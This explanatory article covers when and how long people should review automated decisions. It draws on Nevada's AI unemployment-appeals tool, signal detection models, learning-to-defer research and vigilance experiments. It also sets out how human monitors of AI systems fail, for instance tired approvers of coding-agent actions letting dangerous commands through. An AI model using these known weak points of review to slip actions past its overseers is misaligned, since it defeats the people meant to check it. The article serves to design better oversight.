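# When and how long people should intervene in automated decisions: timing, triggers and the quality of human review

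## What human intervention is, and the five ways its timing can vary

Human oversight means monitoring an automated system, judging its outputs and being able to change or stop them. An intervention is a single act of oversight, such as when a clerk approves a payment, a doctor overrides a suggested diagnosis or a driver takes the wheel. Companies and public bodies rely on interventions where a machine's mistakes could hurt someone, and some laws require oversight. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. How well an intervention works depends largely on when the person steps in, how much time they have, and how long they have already been working.

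In Nevada, for example, a claimant who disputes an unemployment benefits decision can appeal, and a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and issues a written ruling. The state has bought a Google-run tool to draft those rulings. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the tool compares a transcript of the video hearing with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision, which the referee verifies. The department's director said in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* that at least one referee will review each recommendation.

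Nevada's AI tool for unemployment appeals takes five minutes to draft a ruling, and the human check takes another 10 to 30, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Without the tool, a ruling takes from 10 minutes to several hours; another report in The Nevada Independent put the average at three hours. Drafting and checking together take 15 to 35 minutes, which saves much time on the average appeal but none on the simplest.

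The contract requires the tool to write rulings that state workers judge correct nine times in ten. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to draw on all the documents, though the director says both faults are fixed. At 10 to 30 minutes per draft, a referee reviewing for six hours a day would check 12 to 36 drafts. If the tool only just met the contract's standard, about one to four of those would be wrong, and the referee would have to identify which ones.

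### Approving, watching, taking over, looking back

The Nevada referee must sign a decision before it affects the claimant. Lawyers and engineers call this a "human in the loop". *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed this alongside several other arrangements. One is "human on the loop", in which a supervisor monitors the machine and can interrupt it. The machine carries on unless somebody stops it, so a supervisor who looks away in effect agrees to whatever it does next.

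Taking over requires more of a person than interrupting does, because they have to do the task themselves, starting from whatever state the machine left it in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of handover, where the system has failed or reached the limit of what it can do, from error detection. To detect an error, a person has to notice that an output is wrong, often while the system appears to be working normally.

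Review afterwards examines decisions that have already taken effect. Someone samples last month's rulings, or a claimant complains and an official reopens the file. The harm may be done by then, but a reviewer who looks across many files can find patterns that don't show in any single one. Specialists disagree on how much of this counts as oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, concentrates on the period before an output takes effect, which its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes as the stage when a person can do most to prevent harm. Gaube and colleagues also include slower work on aggregate data over days or weeks. The broader definition is more useful for questions of timing, since leaving review until next month is also a choice about when to intervene.

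### The five timing variables

| Variable | What it measures | At the Nevada desk |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | How long a reviewer spends on one decision | 10 to 30 minutes |
| Time on task | How long a reviewer has been watching or reviewing without a break | The referee's stretch of work since the last pause |
| Review rate | The share of automated decisions or actions sent to a person | Every draft |
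| Trigger | The condition that calls a person in | A finished draft |
| Response window | The time between the call for a person and the moment when acting is too late | Whatever remains of the 30 days the office has allowed for a written ruling |

Nevada's trigger is simple because a referee sees every case. Where that is impossible, an office has to choose what sends a case to a person, such as a risk score, low confidence, an alarm, a random draw or a complaint. A system that hands a case to a person instead of deciding it is said to defer. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that defers claims when income records conflict with declared income, and warns that many systems have no way to defer.

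*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a more exact trigger, conformal prediction. The system produces a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. It acts without human input if the set holds a single answer, and a person chooses if there are several. This has raised the joint accuracy of person and system for certain tasks, but when the set holds only a wrong answer, no person sees it before the system acts.

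Staff hours limit both the share of decisions that people can review and the time they can spend on each. If an office makes *N* automated decisions a day and people review a share *r* of them for *t* minutes each, it needs *N* × *r* × *t* minutes of review time a day. Without new staff, doubling the time per case halves the share that people can review.

The response window varies more than any of the others, from a month in Nevada to a fraction of a second beside a factory robot. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, sorted failures by this measure. If a process can run on for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can shut it down. If it fails within a few seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response. Bainbridge argued that nobody should build the process if engineers cannot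 supply that response and failure would be unacceptable. Between those extremes, heavily practised manual responses can gain some time. Her scheme implies that hiring more careful people won't improve oversight when the response window is below a certain length.

### "Time limit" has three meanings

Someone who calls for a time limit on human review may want a minimum time per case, so that nobody signs a ruling unread, a maximum time on task, so that nobody reviews while worn out, or a deadline for acting, so that claimants who need money to pay rent aren't left waiting on an appeal. All three limits are reasonable, but they conflict with one another.

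Suppose four referees each review for six hours a day and 80 drafts arrive daily. If each draft takes at least 20 minutes, they can clear 72 a day, and the backlog grows by eight a day until rulings start to miss the deadline. If compulsory breaks cut the six hours to five, they can clear only 60. Keeping up with all 80 would then leave 15 minutes per draft, which is below the minimum. Adding referees, receiving fewer drafts or reviewing a smaller share of them would solve the problem, but rearranging the referees' time would not.

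A minimum review time also guarantees only that the file stays open. The time needed depends on the judgement involved. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a photograph shows a person driving with deciding whether that person is committing an offence. The second task takes longer, so a single minimum for both would be too long for the first or too short for the second.

### How reviewers go wrong

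Automation bias means following a system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a referee might sign a denial drafted by the system even though a letter in the file supports the claimant.

Automation complacency means checking a system less because it has seemed reliable. For example, after two hundred good drafts, the referee stops looking up the statutes the drafts cite. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator, described the process to The Nevada Independent: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational for people to turn their attention to other work when a system performs well, and that they then learn to be careless over a long run without bad consequences.

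The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to detect fewer rare events the longer they spend on a task. For example, a control-room operator who would notice a drifting gauge in the first ten minutes might miss it in the second hour. Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's wartime-era vigilance research, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens.

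Approval fatigue is reduced attention to each request after many requests to approve. For example, a programmer whose software assistant asks permission before every command clicks "yes" on the sixtieth request without reading it. The EDPS lists a related problem, alert fatigue, among the risks that auditors should look for. Approval fatigue comes from a stream of demands, whereas the vigilance decrement usually occurs during a long watch with almost nothing to do. A designer who adds confirmation prompts to keep a bored supervisor attentive may therefore replace the vigilance decrement with approval fatigue.

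These failures appear as two kinds of error. A miss is a faulty decision that goes unflagged, such as a signed ruling based on the wrong law. A false alarm is a flag on a sound decision, such as a correct ruling that the referee sends back while the claimant waits. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer gathers cues until there seems to be enough evidence to act. The less evidence a reviewer requires, the fewer misses and the more false alarms there will be. A count of misses therefore means little without a count of false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects every draft will have no misses.

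### What a reviewer needs, and what haste and tiredness take away

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions a person must meet to do that.

Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects, which a person lacks if their stop button does nothing. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what might go wrong and which action would help. Self-control is the ability to decide on any of the available courses of action and carry it through. A person watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lose self-control because the work is too dull for anyone to stay attentive. Fitting intentions means that the person wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for others' interests. On this account, a reviewer is effective if and only if all four conditions hold to the degree that the setting requires.

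Time pressure and exhaustion affect different conditions on the list. A reviewer with a few seconds to react to a warning may not learn enough to judge it, which is a loss of epistemic access. In extreme cases the reviewer also loses causal power, because the chance to override lasts a split second and they can't act in time. Exhaustion also reduces epistemic access, but it weakens self-control and fitting intentions as well. More time per case will therefore help a rushed reviewer understand the file, but will do little for one who is too exhausted to care.

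Sterz and colleagues derived these links by argument, and say many still need empirical study. In some real cases, several problems occur together. Polish job centres used a profiling system between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups. According to the EDPS, advisers had the authority to override it but could not use that authority properly, because excessive workloads left them short of time, they had little training, and local managers discouraged them from using it.

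Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If so, an office that gives reviewers three minutes for a file that needs an hour, and then holds them to account for the errors they missed, may be blaming people who were never in a position to be responsible.

### The cases that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge observed in 1983 that designers who try to remove the unreliable human operator still leave that person the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These form "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that tend to be rare and difficult. Losing the easy work makes them harder, because operators get less practice and lose track of what the system is doing. She reported that operators of manual plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn the state of the plant. An operator who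 must take over immediately has no time to do this and has to act on very little information.

Her observation matters for estimating time per case. For example, if nine appeals in ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes three hours, the average is 27 minutes. If a system decides the nine and defers the tenth, every case left for people takes three hours, and a manager who budgets by the old average will underestimate the time needed per case by a factor of nearly seven.

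It also matters for training. *Ironies of Automation* records a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. A later restatement, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), adds that unskilled monitors would not know what to look for. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), from the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, presents the department's drafting tool as an aid for onboarding new staff. It may be a good one, but a referee who learns to rule on appeals by reading the tool's drafts may have little independent sense of when a draft is wrong.

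### What each kind of evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence bear on how long and how often people should intervene. Mathematical models show what follows from stated assumptions, such as how the best review rate changes when a miss becomes more harmful. They can show that a plan could not work even with ideal reviewers, but not whether real reviewers behave as the models assume.

Experiments can answer part of that. A researcher can change one timing variable, hold the rest constant, plant known errors and count how many the volunteers miss. But experiments are less realistic, because volunteers work for an afternoon with little at stake and often see far more errors than they would in a real job.

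Field records cover real stakes and long periods, but they contain only the errors that somebody found, and Bainbridge warned that people report some types more readily than others. Comparisons also mislead when hard cases get more time, because slow review can then look worse than fast review. Such records can easily emphasize speed and leave out accuracy. In its submission for a 2025 award, the Nevada department claimed a cut in turnaround of up to 75% and better consistency, but gave no error rate for the referees. The Nevada Independent later reported that the tool was still some weeks from launch after accuracy problems; *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in the same outlet, says that the state has since rolled it out. Once referees see the tool's draft before they rule, their agreement with it is weak evidence that the draft was right.

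Case reports reconstruct a single failure, sometimes minute by minute. They can establish that a weakness is real and show which of the four conditions failed first, but not how common the weakness is, because investigators seldom write up the days when the same reviewer, with just as little time, caught the mistake.

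## Models of review when attention is limited

A person checking an automated decision has to judge whether the evidence that it is wrong, such as a letter that contradicts the file or a sum that looks too large, is enough to act on. Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical account of that judgement. It separates how well the reviewer can tell wrong decisions from sound ones and how much evidence the reviewer requires before raising a flag. Both affect how many errors the reviewer catches, so a simple count of caught errors can't distinguish between them.

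Suppose each decision gives an impression of wrongness somewhere on a single scale. Sound decisions scatter around a low average in a bell curve, and wrong decisions scatter around a higher one. Sensitivity, or *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At a *d′* of 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer is guessing; at 3 they overlap only slightly. The criterion, *c*, is the point above which the reviewer flags. If *c* counts standard deviations above the average sound decision, then

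share of wrong decisions flagged = Φ(*d′* − *c*)

share of sound decisions flagged = Φ(−*c*)

where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Lowering the criterion raises both shares at once. Only better evidence, more skill or more time raises the sensitivity.

A tired reviewer who catches fewer faults may have become less able to tell them from sound decisions (lower sensitivity), or may only have become more reluctant to flag anything (a stricter criterion). Rest might restore sensitivity, whereas a manager might correct the criterion with clearer instructions.

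The best place for the criterion depends on how common errors are. If a fraction *p* of decisions are wrong, a reviewer who wants the lowest total cost should flag a case only when the evidence is more likely to come from a wrong decision than from a sound one by a factor of at least

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

When 2% of decisions are wrong and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, a reviewer minimizes expected harm by flagging a decision only if the evidence is at least 49 times as likely to appear when the decision is wrong as when it is right. This threshold falls to 1 only if a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm. A reviewer who rarely flags anything may therefore be responding sensibly to the rarity of errors, but will still miss many of them.

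### Why rare errors make most flags false

Suppose a hypothetical benefits office makes 10,000 automated decisions a day, of which 200 are wrong. A trigger flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the correct ones. That produces 1,140 flags a day, 160 on wrong decisions and 980 on correct ones, so only 14% of the flagged decisions are wrong.

The trigger is reasonably good, with a *d′* of about 2.1. But there are 49 sound decisions for each wrong one, so flagging a tenth of the sound decisions and four-fifths of the wrong ones produces about six false flags for each real one. If 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, the same trigger would produce 1,600 real flags and 800 false ones.

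A reviewer who approved all 1,140 flagged decisions without reading them would be right 86% of the time. Agreement between reviewers and the system is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are checking the decisions.

### Long looks at a few cases, or short looks at all of them

The office has ten reviewers who each work six hours a day, for a total of 216,000 seconds. That gives them 189 seconds per decision if they review only the flagged ones, or 21.6 seconds if they review them all.

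Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors among the flagged decisions. The trigger misses 40 of the day's 200 errors, so reviewers catch 144 of the remaining 160, or 72% of the day's total. Reviewing every decision for 21.6 seconds catches more errors if reviewers still catch over 72% of them, which is four-fifths of their catch rate at 189 seconds.

Whether they can do so depends on the trade-off between speed and accuracy. In the simplest model, each second of review adds an independent and equally useful piece of evidence. Sensitivity (*d′*) then grows with the square root of time, so doubling it takes four times as long. Cutting review time from 189 seconds to 21.6 reduces sensitivity to about a third. If reviewers at the slower pace catch 90% of errors and wrongly overturn 10% of sound decisions, their *d′* is about 2.6, and at the faster pace it falls below 0.9. They would then catch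 only about 34% of errors at the same rate of wrongful overturning. To catch 72%, they would have to overturn 39% of sound decisions, or about 3,800 a day.

The square-root model, however, does not account for real evidence running out. For a quick check, such as the driving photograph, five seconds may be enough, and reviewing everything would easily be the best choice. For an appeal that depends on a long hearing transcript, 21.6 seconds is barely enough time to open the file.

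Reviewing everything has two further drawbacks. Reviewers would see 9,800 sound decisions a day instead of 980. Even if they wrongly overturned only 2% at either pace, the number of people whose correct decisions were reversed would rise from about 20 to 196 a day. The 72% figure also depends on all errors being equally easy to spot. If reviewers rely on the same cues as the trigger, they will tend to miss the 40 errors that it misses.

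The office could also change the trigger's own criterion while its sensitivity stays the same:

| Trigger setting | Errors flagged, of 200 | Total flags | Share of flags that are real | Time per flag | Catch rate reviewers need to reach 72% overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: flags 1% of sound decisions | 84 | 182 | 46% | 20 minutes | Impossible |
| Original: flags 10% | 160 | 1,140 | 14% | 189 seconds | 90% |
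| Loose: flags 32% | 190 | 3,290 | 6% | 66 seconds | 76% |
| Review everything | 200 | 10,000 | 2% | 21.6 seconds | 72% |

The strict trigger produces believable flags and gives reviewers plenty of time for each, but it can't reach 72% however good the reviewers are. With the loose trigger, reviewers have to catch 76% with 66 seconds per case, which may be much easier than catching 72% with 21.6 seconds. An office that is thinking of reviewing everything should probably try a looser trigger first.

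### When a system should hand a case over

A system that estimates its own chance of error can hand over each case where the expected cost of deciding exceeds the cost of review. If the system has a chance *p* of being wrong, a wrong decision costs *W*, a review costs *k* and reviewers never err, it should defer when *pW* > *k*. If a wrong decision costs £400 and a review costs £10, it should defer whenever the chance of error is above 2.5%.

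Reviewers do err, so let *q* be the chance that the reviewer gets this case wrong. Handing it over then costs *k* + *qW*, and the system should defer only when

(*p* − *q*) × *W* > *k*

Handing a decision to the reviewer is now worthwhile only if the system's chance of error is at least 2.5 percentage points higher than the reviewer's. If the system has a 3% chance of error and an exhausted reviewer has a 4% chance, handing over the decision makes an error more likely, even when review is free.

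*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice of deferring cases when a system's own confidence is low to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. More recent "learning to defer" methods also estimate the person's chance of being right. If review costs nothing and all errors are equally bad, the rule is to give each case to the person or system most likely to get it right.

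These rules all judge one case at a time, so they can select more cases than staff have time to review. For example, 3,000 cases might pass the test on a day when the office has time for only 1,140. A review then costs more than the reviewer's pay, because the same minutes could have caught an error in another file. The office therefore has to raise *k* until the queue fits the hours available.

The problem grows when organisations automate more work without hiring more reviewers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, lists failures to expect when many AI agents work together, including oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

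### Dividing cases among reviewers with limited hours

The case-by-case rule also goes wrong when reviewers differ in skill. If one analyst is better than every colleague and the machine on every type of case, the rule assigns every case to that analyst. Alves and colleagues, some of them at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, designed DeCCaF to prevent this.

DeCCaF has three parts. One model estimates how likely each application is to be fraudulent. Another estimates how likely each analyst is to decide each case correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases to maximize correct decisions overall without exceeding any analyst's case limit. Each batch covers a working period such as a day, because analysts' spare time next week can't be used for today's cases. The estimates for analysts come from ordinary records in which only one person decided each case, whereas earlier methods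 for teams generally needed every analyst's decision on every training case.

The researchers tested it on artificial bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, generated from real anonymised ones. An alert model screened the applications first, and only those it flagged went on for review. Only about 11% of alerts were real fraud with one alert setting and about 6% with a looser one, the same problem the invented office has. In the main test, a missed fraud cost about 17 times as much as a wrongly rejected applicant.

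Across the tests, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. In one of the main settings, where a missed fraud counts as 1, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 when the machine decided alone. Dividing the alerts at random among the machine and nine analysts reduced it to 4.0, and DeCCaF reduced it to 3.4. About half of the improvement over the machine alone therefore came from involving the analysts, and the rest from choosing who got which case.

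Matching cases to people works only if the office can predict how well people will do. When missed fraud was most costly, the model of the analysts did worse than chance at ranking which decisions they would get right. In that case, with the stricter alert setting, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment.

The nine analysts were also simulated, with error rates that depended on the application and its alert score but not on how much work the analyst had already done. Each analyst, like the machine, received roughly a tenth of the alerts. The experiment therefore tests who should review a case, but not how many cases people should review. Its objective counts total cost, regardless of which applicants are affected by the errors.

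Alves and colleagues also point out that the best analyst may receive the hardest cases and then look worse in performance reviews. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new data for the models.

### Reviewers who tire

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models a reviewer whose accuracy changes with the number of cases they have reviewed. Its method, FALCON, decides whether to send each new case to a person based on the case itself and the number of cases it has already sent. It might send a hard case to a fresh reviewer but let the machine decide an equally hard one at the end of the session.

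The simulated reviewer warms up and then declines. If *n* is the number of cases reviewed so far, accuracy rises until it peaks at case *n*ₚ:

accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (*n* / *n*ₚ)²

After the peak it falls along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(*s*(*n* − *m*)))

where *m* is the midpoint of the decline and *s* sets its steepness. FALCON learns by trial and error which cases to hand over, within limits on the person's total workload. When it defers too often during training, the penalty for deferring goes up; when it defers too seldom, a separate penalty pushes it to defer more.

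The researchers compared FALCON with four methods that treat human accuracy as constant. One test used everyday pictures in 100 categories, and the score was roughly the average accuracy across all possible divisions of work between person and machine. When the simulated person stayed accurate throughout, FALCON scored 79.6 and the best of the other methods scored 78.8. The scores were 76.9 and 73.1 with ordinary fatigue, and 72.4 and 67.4 with rapid fatigue. In these tests, each method was trained and tested on the same kind of fatigue. FALCON also did better than the other methods on fatigue patterns that were not in its training.

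The widening gap makes sense in terms of *p* and *q*. The machine alone was right on 65% of these pictures. In the rapid-fatigue test, the person's accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases, so a method that kept deferring as before would end up passing cases from the machine to a less accurate person.

None of these tests involved live reviewers. One used a decline recorded among radiologists reading mammograms, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON again outperformed the other methods. Because the test applied that decline to simulated decisions about images of colon tissue, it shows how FALCON performs under a realistic rate of decline but not how real reviewers would respond to the method.

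FALCON's assumptions limit its use for planning working hours. It assumes that every case tires the reviewer equally and that accuracy doesn't recover until the next session, so a manager can't use it to decide when to schedule a break. It also assumes that cases decided by the machine add no fatigue, so it leaves out the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long, uneventful monitoring.

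### How more review can let more danger through

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) applies the idea of a tiring reviewer to AI coding agents, which can run commands, edit files and release software. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest wait for a person to approve or reject them.

Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, many of them deliberately difficult: 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. In an initial analysis with no fatigue, letting through an action that should have been blocked carried 50 times the penalty of a false alarm. Sending almost everything to the reviewer then gave the lowest penalty.

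Turan next made the reviewer's reliability depend on load. If ℓ is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the chance of correctly catching a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review. Reliability then drops by two percentage points per review, to 90% at the 30th and 50% at the 50th, until it reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

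An action can now cause harm if the guard lets it through without review or if a tired reviewer approves it. With a capacity of 10, the best policy sends 64% of actions to the reviewer and lets 56% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 69% when every action is reviewed. With a capacity of 25, the best review rate is still 64%, and 42% of dangerous actions get through, compared with 57% under full review. With a capacity of 50, the best rate rises to 72%, and 22% get through, compared with 39% under full review.

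Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, as the paper acknowledges. The simulation involved no human reviewers, and its finding that the best rate is below 100% follows from its assumptions. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, so real reviewers would probably let more through.

The formula helps explain why reviewing less can work better. Adding up *r*(ℓ) shows that 80 reviews by a tiring reviewer are worth about 52 perfect ones, while all 125 are worth about 61. Each extra review still adds something under this curve, so an office whose trigger chose actions at random would catch the most danger by reviewing everything. Reviewing less works better in Turan's test because the guard's scores are informative enough that the actions it keeps out of the queue are mostly safe. Those actions would otherwise use up the reviewer's attention before some of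 the dangerous ones arrived.

The 64% review rate should not become a target elsewhere, because two-thirds of Turan's test actions count as dangerous, whereas errors in most working systems are rare. Suppose the ten reviewers in the invented benefits office tired along the same curve, with a capacity of 25 and no time pressure. At the original setting, each would receive 114 flags a day, and together they would catch about 82 of the 200 errors. If they reviewed everything, each would have 1,000 cases, and together they would catch only 47 errors. A stricter trigger that flagged 3% of sound decisions and 60% of wrong ones would send each reviewer about 41 cases, and together they would catch about 111 errors. That is close to the best they could do with this trigger's sensitivity. With the same fatigue curve, the best review rate is therefore about 4% here, compared with 64% in Turan's test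 set.

The best rate could also depend on who judges which actions are dangerous. Turan had an AI model label the same actions in the roles of a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. Agreement between the roles was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model labelled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious one.

### How much review two similar systems need

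If the value of review depends on sending people the right cases, a system's overall accuracy is an incomplete guide to how many reviewers it needs. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions from clinical audits. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and verdicts below a confidence threshold went to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

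(share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts) + (share reviewed × accuracy of review)

Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, with GPT-5.4 right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. In an office with 10,000 cases a day, that difference would mean 960 extra reviews. At three minutes each, they would require eight more people reviewing for six hours a day.

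Those review rates look high for a gain of three or four percentage points, partly because the researchers were statistically cautious. They used half of the cases to choose each threshold, aiming for 81%, and then checked on the other half that even a cautious estimate of reliability cleared the 76% target. By their formula, people reviewing verdicts at random would have had to check nearly half of them to reach 81% with either system. Selecting verdicts by stated confidence therefore reduced the amount of review for both systems, by roughly twice as much for Sonnet 5 as for GPT-5.4.

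The number of different confidence values a system gives matters too, because it limits where an office can set the threshold for review. Across all the cases, one system gave only five values, while another gave 36. With only five, an office may have to review many more cases than it wants or accept lower reliability.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without measuring it, that clinicians would resolve 90% of reviewed cases correctly. Under that assumption, no threshold in their test could raise reliability above 90%, because the system's verdicts accepted without review were less accurate than the reviewers' verdicts. An organisation that wanted 95% would need better reviewers, or a system whose most confident verdicts were more accurate than the reviewers'.

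Assuming a constant review accuracy of 90% also leaves out the effects that Turan and Zhang and colleagues modelled. Cases with low confidence may be harder than average, as Chatrath and colleagues note, and a clinician who reviews 39% of a caseload has less time for each case than one who reviews 30%. To show how much a system depends on review accuracy, Chatrath and colleagues propose reporting the lowest accuracy at which it would still meet its target. An office could then compare that figure with its own reviewers' accuracy at their real workload.

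## Experiments on long watches, rare faults and repeated prompts

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In experiments he published in 1948, people watched a simulated radar display called the Clock Test for two hours and reported occasional signals. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, their detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

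Many later experiments found the same decline in other tasks. It was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15. The half-hour limit on effective attention that Bainbridge took from Mackworth's research therefore falls near the end of the decline. An employer who relieves watchers every 30 minutes does so after most of the decline has happened, and even 15-minute shifts would prevent at most half of it.

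How well people keep watch also depends on how events are presented. People do worse when they have more harmless events to inspect, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same. A person watching a fast-scrolling log may therefore miss more than someone watching a slow one. Signals that last longer are easier to catch, up to about four seconds, and people generally monitor sounds more reliably than pictures. In one experiment, making the sounds abruptly louder halfway through a watch improved detection for the rest of the session.

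People in these experiments also reported fewer false signals as time went on. When correct and false reports both decline, it is usually because people have started to require more evidence before reporting a signal. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that they may be learning how rare signals are. The ability to tell signals from other events declines mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, a fast stream of events or something to hold in memory. A break might therefore help someone comparing documents against remembered rules more than someone waiting for an obvious alarm.

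### Monitoring a machine while doing other work

Mackworth's watchers had only one task, whereas people who supervise automated systems often have several. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, asked 40 people to fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. In some conditions the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, and in others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

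After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. The constant routines included consistently poor ones as well as good ones, so a steady record may be enough to make people check less, even if it is poor.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability changed, so the failures were evidently not hard to see. People missed them when other tasks competed for their attention, which fits the argument by Sterz and colleagues that it is rational to look elsewhere while a system performs well. If the result carries over to office work, a referee who only checks drafts should catch more errors than one who checks them between other duties. However, the experiment used only a flight simulator and a few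 hours of practice.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a similar simulation to test a remedy. Volunteers steered and managed fuel over three 30-minute sessions while the computer monitored the engines. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and handed it back. In another, only those who had been missing too many failures did so. In the control groups, the computer monitored the engines throughout.

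All the groups detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had used it detected significantly more failures than before, although the computer was doing the task again. The benefit appeared over the remaining 40 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether it would last a whole shift. The control groups had no comparable change of activity, so the volunteers may have benefited from the variety as much as from handling the engines themselves.

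Returning the task only to people who are missing failures would interrupt fewer people. But an employer would first have to know who was missing which failures, and ordinary work records don't show that.

### Faults that hardly ever appear

In watch-keeping experiments, the signal usually appears only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a case file or an X-ray stays in view until the reviewer moves on. A reviewer might therefore be expected to miss less.

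In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched for tools in cluttered pictures, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that after a long run of correct "nothing here" answers, people give up each search sooner, often before they would have found the target.

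Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) tested whether people miss rare targets because they fail to see them or because they answer too fast. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 pictures for tools in a session of about 80 minutes. Ten of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Nobody told them whether their answers were right.

| Share of pictures containing a tool | Tools missed without a correction key | Tools missed with a correction key |
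|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

The people with the key had missed 27% of the rarest tools before making corrections, so they corrected well over half of these misses. Almost all of their corrections fixed a miss, and false alarms stayed below 1%. In many of the misses, therefore, the person had seen the tool but had already pressed "absent". With only ten people in each group, the experiment might have failed to detect a small remaining effect of rarity.

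These volunteers answered in under three seconds on average. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so hasty keypresses are unlikely to explain cancers missed in clinics. A programmer who approves commands one after another works at a pace closer to the volunteers', and being able to take back the last answer might help there. The programmer would have to do so before the command runs, because an approved deletion can be irreversible.

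Rarity mostly changes people's criterion, the amount of evidence they require before reporting a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a large shift, while sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, didn't reliably change. This agrees with the calculation of the best criterion, under which a reviewer who expects few errors should flag less often.

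The true shift is probably smaller than reported. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every picture whether they were right. This feedback mostly confirms "nothing here" answers, so people learn that targets are rare. Few workplaces give such feedback, and Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may overstate the problem in workplaces.

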